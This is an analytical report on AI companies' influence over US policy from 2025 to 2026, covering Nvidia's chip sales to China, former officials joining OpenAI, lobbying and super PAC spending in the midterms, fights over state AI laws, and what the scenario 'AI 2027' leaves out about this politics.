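Officials can apparently come to hold the AI industry's preferred position without having worked in the industry. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). A month earlier, he had argued against a pause on the grounds that other countries would keep developing AI.

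### How Nvidia got permission to sell to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. Three months later the president reversed the decision. The April decision shows what the government wanted before it changed course, which is rarely known in disputes about influence.

Huang and Sacks first met after Sacks joined the administration, and people who know them told the Times that they became close that spring. Huang argued that export limits would push Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own. Sacks made the same case in White House meetings and worked to remove Biden-era limits on sales to other countries. In May he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips, most of them Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Some officials feared that China would get access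 to the chips. Analysts thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion.

The ban on direct sales to China remained. Sacks told colleagues that the ban was sending customers to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. In July he and Huang took this argument to Trump in the Oval Office, and Trump cleared the sales before the meeting ended. By September Sacks was urging senators to strip a defence bill of new limits on chip exports, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). In December Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and 25% of the sales were to go to the US government.

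There are several other explanations. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of a bargain to resume those exports. The 25% share gave the government money from each H200 sold. Huang could also reach the president directly, and Nvidia says that Lutnick, rather than Sacks, was its main contact on foreign sales. The argument about Huawei may also be right. Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had formed his view by talking to many people and that none of his holdings gained from the Emirates deal.

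The meeting probably affected when the ban ended, but it's much less clear that the ban would have stayed in place without it. The best evidence on that would be what Sacks thought about chip exports before he met Huang, and what Trump's trade negotiators had already offered China. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, two parts of the case for capture are fairly strong, since policy shifted in Nvidia's favor and Nvidia worked for the change. Someone alleging capture would still have to show that the sales harmed the public and that the lobbying caused an appreciable part of the reversal.

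Nvidia's victory was also not one for the labs. Anthropic has publicly opposed selling advanced chips to China, where they would help its competitors.

### From government to OpenAI

*How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired more than a dozen people with national-security experience, from both parties, since early 2024. In January 2024, the company dropped its ban on military uses of its models. Katrina Mulligan, who had worked for senior Pentagon officials under President Biden, joined the next month to lead its national-security partnerships. General Paul Nakasone, who had just retired after six years as head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, joined the board that June. The company also hired two former aides to Senator Lindsey Graham, Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, and both are registered to lobby for it.

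Burke thinks OpenAI benefited from these hires when it signed with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Joseph Larson, a former Pentagon AI official who heads OpenAI's government business, reportedly led that deal after the Pentagon contacted him. But the Pentagon badly needed a supplier that would accept its terms, and xAI accepted them too. Larson's connections better explain why the deal came quickly than why the Pentagon wanted one.

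In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels to serve as part-time advisers. They were Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former research chief; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. OpenAI won a $200 million Pentagon agreement the same month, though the timing isn't evidence that the commissions helped. Burke reports that neither Weil nor McGrew had to recuse himself from future contract talks between the Pentagon and OpenAI. Anyone who advises the Pentagon while working for one of its suppliers should have to recuse themselves from such talks.

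According to MeriTalk, Dean Ball joined Kratsios's office in mid-April 2025, became the main author of the AI Action Plan and left on 11 August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The foundation announced his next move in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He started on 6 July 2026, with a small team that helps OpenAI's leaders shape policy on frontier AI. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he said he saw a chance to shape a new kind of institution. A one-year ban on joining a lab after leaving government would have delayed him by about five weeks.

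Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has worked for the government's testing center, CAISI, under two administrations. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has since put him on its board and on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Those roles put him in a better position to restrain the company than most regulators are.

### What a connection to a senator is worth

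Former officials earn more as lobbyists than other people do, but that might be because they are more capable or know how government works, rather than because of their connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates connections from knowledge by examining how business changed for lobbyists who were former congressional staff after their old boss left Congress. The departure removes the lobbyist's connection to that member without reducing the lobbyist's knowledge.

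They took the reports that lobbying firms filed every six months from 1998 to 2008 and matched the lobbyists' names with employment records from Congress. This gave them 1,113 former staffers, of whom 88 lost a senator and 145 lost a representative during the period. About half of the departures were retirements, and election defeats were the next largest group. In simplified form, they estimated

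log(revenue) = *a* + *b* × (former bosses still in office) + controls

where *a* is a separate constant for each lobbyist, so that each is compared with his own record. The controls include experience and whatever happened in the same half-year to lobbyists connected to the same party and chamber. A party's loss of power therefore can't explain the result.

For senators, *b* was 0.24, which the paper reports as a 24% fall in a lobbyist's revenue when the senator leaves. Strictly, a fall of 0.24 in a logarithm is about 21%, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 31%. The paper estimates the loss at $182,000 a year for a lobbyist with the median revenue. Revenue hadn't been declining before the senator left. It dropped in the first six months afterward and was still about 20% lower three years later.

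The loss depended heavily on the senator's power. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found losses of 36% when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations, but detected no loss when the senator had sat on neither. Losing a representative cost about 10%, barely distinguishable from zero, but losing one on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee cost 35%. Former staffers were also less likely to work as lobbyists once their senator had left office.

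This is strong evidence that clients pay for access, but access to one former boss seems to be a minority of what they pay for, since more than three quarters of the revenue remains after he leaves. The rest could come from knowledge, reputation or friendships with other people in Congress, which the study couldn't measure.

The study has no direct evidence about laws or votes. Clients presumably expect something for their money, but they may get only a meeting or an early warning of a bill they can't stop. The study also leaves out lobbyists whom companies employ directly, such as Rimkunas and Dorn, because nobody can tell how much revenue each of them brings in. It also found that a party's control of Congress raises the revenue of lobbyists connected to that party. If the findings apply to Rimkunas and Dorn anyway, their connection to Graham, who chairs the Budget Committee, should be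 worth less whenever Republicans don't control the Senate.

Sacks kept his access to Trump after stepping down as czar. Two months later, he persuaded Trump to delay an executive order that would have asked developers to show the government new models up to 90 days before release, as The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reports. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum to 30 days. People outside government face fewer ethics rules than officials, so an adviser who leaves but still has access to the president can have more freedom than one who stays.

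Sacks didn't always get his way in office. He wanted his podcast to host the July 2025 summit at which Trump unveiled the AI Action Plan, but the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, insisted on a co-host. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Sacks's spokeswoman said that no such reception took place and that the podcast lost money on the summit.

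| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: who hosts the AI summit? | Sacks: his podcast alone. Wiles: no endorsement of the podcast | Shared | Wiles: White House backing | State |
| July 2025: let Nvidia sell the H20 to China? | Nvidia and Sacks: sales. Some officials: limits | Nvidia on its market, agencies on China's military | Government: export licences. Nvidia: very little | Company, with the president's agreement |
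| May–June 2026: early access to new models | Some officials: up to 90 days. Sacks: nothing like a licence | Labs | President: his signature. Labs: their participation | Company, mostly |

### Shared outlook, later jobs and expertise

Access lets a company make its argument to an official, but an official who shares the company's outlook may already believe it. Sacks told a White House dinner in September 2025 that it was an honour "to have a foot in each one of these worlds". If he already thought before he met Huang that American technology should spread everywhere, Nvidia gained a well-placed ally without changing his mind. This is Kwak's problem of telling cultural capture from ordinary conviction, which a list of investments can't solve.

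The hope of a later job works differently, because it can influence an official who disagrees with the company. In Dal Bó's model, a firm can reward silence with a future job. An example would be an official whose decisions changed once a job seemed possible. Ball doesn't fit this well, because in the spring, before OpenAI announced that it was hiring him, he called the White House's request to hold back Mythos an improvised licensing regime. Labs can also hire people who already agree with them. This looks the same from outside, although nobody has changed a decision to please a future employer. Such hiring may still influence officials who stay in government, if they notice which opinions lead to good jobs.

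These people bring some knowledge that the government lacks. Krishnan was part of the team that got Google, Microsoft and xAI to agree in May 2026 to let the government test their models before release. Companies may have found it easier to hand an unreleased model to someone they knew. Richmond reports in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to* that Ball complained, around the time he joined OpenAI, that about 15 people without deep knowledge of AI were improvising federal policy on it. The number is his guess, and he had an interest in the complaint, but an office like that would have trouble judging whether Huang was right about Huawei and would have to ask Nvidia.

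Banning such moves would therefore have a drawback. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues add that the prospect of a well-paid career afterwards may attract able people to government jobs that pay badly. They also think waiting periods could work, because connections lose their value when the politician leaves office. Expertise in AI also goes out of date quickly, so a long ban would deter the people the government most needs.

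A person's last job is a weak guide to what they will do in the next one, and some people who cross over act against their old side. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, had been an executive at Uber. Clayton spent years representing banks and was mostly friendly to business as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but he brought cases against the young crypto industry. Ball wrote the administration's AI plan, and a senior official and a key adviser later attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). None of these cases is clear-cut. Michael punished one lab while signing contracts with its competitors, and Ball's criticism of the government suits his new employer.

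### Advisers without names

Leaving the president's advisers unnamed does little harm to the scene in which they talk him out of nationalizing OpenBrain. Almost anyone who owns a large technology company has reason to fear the precedent of nationalization, so Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks would probably all have given the same advice. Naming advisers would also have dated the story, since Sacks and Krishnan had both left their posts by the summer of 2026, more than six months before the scene takes place.

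Treating tech leaders as a single group, as *AI 2027* does, is more harmful when their companies want different things. An adviser from Nvidia might urge the president to sell chips to China, while one from OpenBrain would want to keep those chips from DeepCent. In *AI 2027*, nobody around the president makes Nvidia's case. Readers also can't compare an adviser's recommendation with his holdings, or ask whether someone like Wiles could have overruled him. No official in the story quits to work for OpenBrain, although the company would have an easier time in Washington if it were about to hire the best-informed people there.

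The gap matters most in July 2027, when the trailing companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down and the president sides with OpenBrain. Trump's real council includes Meta's chief executive and Google's co-founder but nobody from OpenAI. If the fictional president had a similar council, OpenBrain's competitors would be advising him on whether to regulate OpenBrain, and AI 2027 would have to explain why he sided with a company that had no seat on the council.

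## Lobbying, campaign money and state AI laws

A company can get an export licence through an adviser who persuades the president, but only Congress can pass a statute for it. A note in *AI 2027* lists overriding state laws among the favours a friendly White House could do for OpenBrain. Many technology companies have asked for this since 2025, but by December 2026 a friendly White House had still not done it. Scenarios mostly show company leaders persuading the president in a meeting, and leave out most of what happens in Congress, state capitals and election campaigns, where companies often spend money to oppose each other.

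### What the labs spend in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the watchdog group POGO's analysis of the companies' disclosures. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

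These are small sums for such companies. OpenAI spends $7.5 million in 15 days searching its old records for incidents. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that covered all issues, not just AI.

The companies had many bills to lobby on, since members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 related to AI, about half of them meant to reduce harm. Some of the companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The companies' total spending also includes money spent on opposite sides of the same question. Nvidia wants to sell advanced chips to China and Anthropic opposes such sales, so if each spent another $1 million on that dispute, the total would rise by $2 million and the policy might not change.

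### Two networks of AI money

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 to support candidates who prefer light federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how the group copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which had built a huge fund, punished its opponents and given money to allies in both parties. By its own account, Leading the Future's network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The network's nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

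The largest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

It is unclear how far OpenAI supports the group. The $25 million came from the Brockmans, not the company, but Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and would benefit from the policies he is paying to promote. Many OpenAI employees evidently felt his gift reflected on them. Their protests led him to drop a second $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. OpenAI's employees therefore had more effect on Brockman's political giving than employees at Google and OpenAI had on their companies' Pentagon contracts.

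Anthropic's role is easier to identify because the company itself gave the money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead the wider Public First network. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future and similar groups.

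Anthropic's donations deserve as much suspicion as Brockman's, because strict rules could also burden competitors that have done less safety work. But it is harder for one company to capture the federal government when another is spending tens of millions of dollars to get the opposite result.

### Alex Bores and the midterms

As a state legislator, Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. In June 2026 he lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big spent about $8 million against him in the race, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

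Bores blamed his loss on AI "oligarchs". Their spending may have decided the race, but his side had nearly twice as much money, and voters in a crowded primary consider many things besides ads about AI. The victory also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilized supporters of AI safety and set off the protests at OpenAI, so an $8 million campaign contributed to the loss of a $25 million gift. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would give no more.

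Most of the candidates each network backed won in November. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million in the elections and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

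Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect.

The network lost most of its competitive races, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The biggest loss was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate race in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Groups in or close to the network had spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million backing her, depending on which committees one counts. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two other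 losing Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

Other technology donors did no better. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Bores told them that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. But Democrats were gaining ground across the country, so the results don't show how many Republicans would have lost if AI had not been an issue.

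Some of the winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails".

### Why spending is a poor measure of power

Economists sometimes describe political spending as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money. If one side spends $54 million and the other $63 million, the first has a chance of 54/117, or 46%. If both double their spending, its chance is still 46%. An observer would see twice as much AI money in politics, although neither side had gained any power. (Real elections are messier than this. The same formula would have given Bores's side a 65% chance.)

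Groups may also spend more because they are losing. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, put money into Graham's race in the final weeks, when her seat looked increasingly at risk. Comparing spending with results in such races could wrongly suggest that AI money causes defeat. The rise in lobbying could likewise be a response to political pressure, since it came while the public was turning against data centres and Congress was investigating the labs.

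Donors can also fund politicians who already agree with them. In May, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future was backing Representative Jay Obernolte in his 2 June primary. On 4 June, he published a draft bill to override some state AI laws. The group probably chose him for views he already held, although the timing looks suspicious. It had praised him as one of Congress's "proven legislative champions" on AI. Its money may still help him stay in Congress.

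Spending can also understate a group's power. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill for fear of the group responsible, even if it spent nothing in her district. Evidence of this would have to come from bills that legislators abandoned or weakened after June. The November results may have reversed the effect for some legislators. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's money.

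Even a weak lobby can be effective if it only wants to block laws. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes. The law his own group wants would also need 60 votes.

### The attempts to override state laws

Congress first came close to pre-empting state AI laws in 2025. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into its budget bill, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart. But Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) recounts that he and his allies also failed to get pre-emption into the annual defence law. Both attempts failed even though Republicans controlled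 both chambers and the president was on the industry's side.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It threatened states that had such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. The legislation it proposed would not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI.

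Republican states were vulnerable to the funding threat, but some of their leaders resisted. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" and said Florida would go on regulating AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He was right about the law, because only Congress or a valid federal rule based on a statute can pre-empt state law.

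The administration then moved slowly. It created the task force in January 2026, and in March the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress for a light national standard. In May the Commerce Department's list and two other parts of the plan were still stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no power to do this.

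Colorado is the administration's best example of success. Its AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's frontier AI company, xAI, sued to overturn the act, and so did the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

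The Colorado case is weaker evidence of corporate power than the order of events suggests. xAI got much of what it wanted, but Governor Polis had wanted something similar for two years. He had doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024, and he asked legislators to revise it. The state had already postponed it once. The lawsuits may still have led Colorado to act sooner, and its officials may have wanted to avoid an expensive defence.

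Pre-emption could help small companies, because following fifty different sets of rules is expensive and they can afford the lawyers less easily than OpenAI can. Whether it favours the industry depends mostly on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recalled that the main objection to the 2025 ban was that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

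Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to answer that objection. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. It would preserve state protections for children and state rules for people and companies that use AI.

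After the election, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that federal law would set a floor. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. If Congress chose 15 days and required every state to use that deadline, New York would lose its stricter rule. If 15 days were a floor, New York could keep its rule, and only states that allowed more time would have to change theirs. Companies would then still face different rules in different states, which their lobbying was meant to end. Democrats take over the House in January, so the industry may get a worse offer in 2027 than it could have had in 2026.

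### State laws that companies supported

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The company said that it and other leading labs already followed many of these practices, so the law would add relatively little to its burden and would stop competitors from abandoning the practices.

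More than a year earlier, a former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had predicted this kind of support. The staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors then have to match it while its own costs barely rise. Other interviewees suggested that some executives sincerely want to protect the public, or that a company supports a rule because a rival's unpopular conduct makes the rule politically useful. Anthropic could have all three motives.

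SB 53 is also weaker than an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting down the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Policy therefore moved toward what the industry had wanted and worked for. But Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Someone who alleges capture would have to show that SB 1047 was better for the public and that the companies, rather than the governor's own doubts or the academics' advice, appreciably affected the outcome.

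New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and she negotiated a version much closer to California's law. Her version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. When she signed it in December, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and asked for a federal law as well. Six months later, a group funded in large part by OpenAI's president helped defeat the law's author. OpenAI's real preference is unclear. It may have wanted a mild law in place of a strict one, or its president may disagree with its policy staff. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

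Illinois regulates how companies collect fingerprints and face scans, and how employers use AI to make decisions about workers. The first of these laws dates from 2008, years before OpenAI existed, so a frontier lab's support can't explain it. Both laws apply mostly to businesses that use the technology, and the FRONTIER Act would leave such rules in place.

Company support by itself is poor evidence either that a law is good or that a company has captured the legislature. It is more informative to ask what the law makes the supporter do that it was not doing already, and what legislators removed to win its support. A firm deadline for reporting incidents would probably benefit the public even if Anthropic wanted it for selfish reasons, considering that OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. (California's definition of a critical incident may be too narrow to cover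 a breach like that.)

An accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* argues that industry interests sometimes warn of capture to block regulation, because people who distrust big companies take the warning seriously. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. He might have been right, but he also opposed the state rules that Anthropic supported. People on both sides can make the accusation, so it needs the same proof whoever makes it.

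| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: ban enforcement of state AI laws? | Many technology firms for, most states against | Mostly shared | Senators: votes. Firms: donations | Senate, against the firms |
| Sept 2025: pass SB 53? | Legislators and Anthropic for, several other firms wary | Labs on their own safety work | Governor: his signature. Labs: their support | State, with Anthropic's agreement |
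| Dec 2025: how strict a law in New York? | Legislature: high fines. Firms: a milder law | Labs on their own safety work | Governor: her signature | Companies on the terms, state on having a law |
| May 2026: rewrite Colorado's act? | xAI and the Justice Department: no such act. Governor: a lighter one | Mostly shared | State: enforcement. xAI: its lawsuit | Company, with the governor's agreement |
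| Nov 2026: floor or uniform rule? | Many firms: one rule. Trahan: a floor | Mostly shared | Both parties: votes in Congress | Undecided |

### What researchers have counted

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Academic capture, in which companies shape research through money and access to computing power, came up in ten, and information management in nine. Only four experts thought donations were already an important mechanism, but the interviews took place before Leading the Future existed. Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured.

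These numbers show which kinds of influence well-informed people had noticed. An expert who often saw lobbyists brief congressional staff would mention it whether or not the briefings changed anyone's vote. The table may also have prompted people to name mechanisms they would otherwise have forgotten. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, which made the answers more independent but excluded the people who knew what the companies intended.

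*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. This suggests that capture is hard to recognize consistently, even for researchers who wrote the definitions together.

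The lobbying count also depended heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers took 25 from a collection that they and their colleagues had built up while discussing capture, and lobbying appeared in 40% of these. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025, and lobbying appeared in 3% of those. If reporters write more about lobbying during a summit, the count rises even when companies lobby no more than before.

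Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would exclude many of the 27 mechanisms, such as hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and ignoring existing laws. A company that is taken to court for ignoring copyright law has not captured the legal system. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent or causes of capture, but they say policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their list is useful for deciding where to look for capture, but showing that it is an emergency would require separate evidence.

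Public comments offer a more direct record of what companies tell regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, although earlier research had warned that companies could gain power over regulators by flooding them with technical information.

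That result should reassure people about one channel of influence, but it may not capture the labs' main advantage. A company can support claims about its own frontier model by describing unpublished tests, while a university has to cite somebody else's work. Companies can also leave the detailed argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies that make their case privately instead of submitting comments aren't counted at all.

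Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. They point to Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which agencies that cited a public comment left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. An agency may discuss a company's argument at length mainly to protect itself in court.

None of the three studies compares what officials did with what they would have done without the industry's efforts. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues came closer by following lobbyists after the senators they had worked for left office, but they measured the lobbyists' income, not policy. New York may be a good place to try something similar for AI, because both versions of the RAISE Act are public. A researcher could check which of Hochul's changes first appeared in a company's letter, and whether she had asked for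 the same changes before receiving it.

### What scenarios lose by leaving this out

*AI 2027* probably overestimates what OpenBrain could get from the president alone. Trump favoured pre-empting state AI laws, appointed advisers who worked for it, ordered lawsuits and threatened to withhold money, but most of those laws remained in force. A company that wants lasting protection from state laws needs a majority in the House and usually 60 senators, many of whom must consider rivals' donations and angry voters.

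The story may also give the wrong reason for one of OpenBrain's victories. In July 2027 the trailing companies demand immediate regulation but fail because the president supports OpenBrain. Even if the president stayed neutral, a bill to slow the leading lab would be unlikely to pass the Senate, since OpenBrain would need only 41 senators to block it.

The bigger change would come in February 2027, when OpenBrain briefs the executive branch about Agent-2 and ignores Congress. In reality, the House that takes office in January 2027 will have a Democratic majority, and several of its members won their seats by promising to restrain AI companies. OpenBrain would have to keep Agent-2 secret from people with a political reason to investigate it. A committee chair who heard a rumour about the model could subpoena documents without waiting for the president or for a leak to the *New York Times*.

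Campaign money would matter less in those months, because OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-5 well within the two years between the regular federal elections of November 2026 and November 2028. It would matter much more in a slower scenario. Plan A starts with one presidential election and has to survive two more, in 2032 and 2036. In each, the companies whose training it limits could fund a candidate who promises to end it.

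## The White House accord of September 2026

At a lunch on 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Passing a law usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, but a president can sign an agreement with companies without Congress. Some of the leaders had disagreed publicly that month about whether AI development should slow down. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's chief executive speaks to the president as if for the whole industry, which no one at the lunch could do.

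### What the companies and the president wanted

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the labs. In July more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that had encouraged Kokotajlo. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signers. Experts told Nolan that no lab can risk slowing down alone, and that the labs want a government-backed check that all of them are slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had talked to wanted only the option to pause later, not a pause now.

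On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate their speed, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised the same for OpenAI, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days before the essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

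Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July petition. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was right that a company can hold back a bad model without anyone's permission, but that doesn't help a lab that wants to slow down and fears that a competitor won't.

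Axios had reported on 14 September that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On the Saturday before the lunch he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Jensen Huang and David Sacks had advised him, according to Axadle Times, and he favoured largely unrestricted development. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the day before the lunch that a moratorium or heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

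However, the administration had already restricted the labs that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Trump may therefore object more to rules than to government control of the labs. A law on model releases would also bind his own officials, who would have to apply published conditions and defend their decisions in court.

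### How Zuckerberg's draft became the president's accord

According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg next talked to Huang about principles the executives could bring to their next meeting with Trump. He then sent a draft to the others, and Huang helped gather support for it.

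Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text beforehand. Meta declined to comment.

All these sources are anonymous, but two news organizations reached the same conclusion, so Zuckerberg's leading role is fairly well established. The officials' role is much less clear. Only the successive drafts would show which words the officials added, and whether Amodei or anyone from OpenAI asked for stronger terms and failed to get them.

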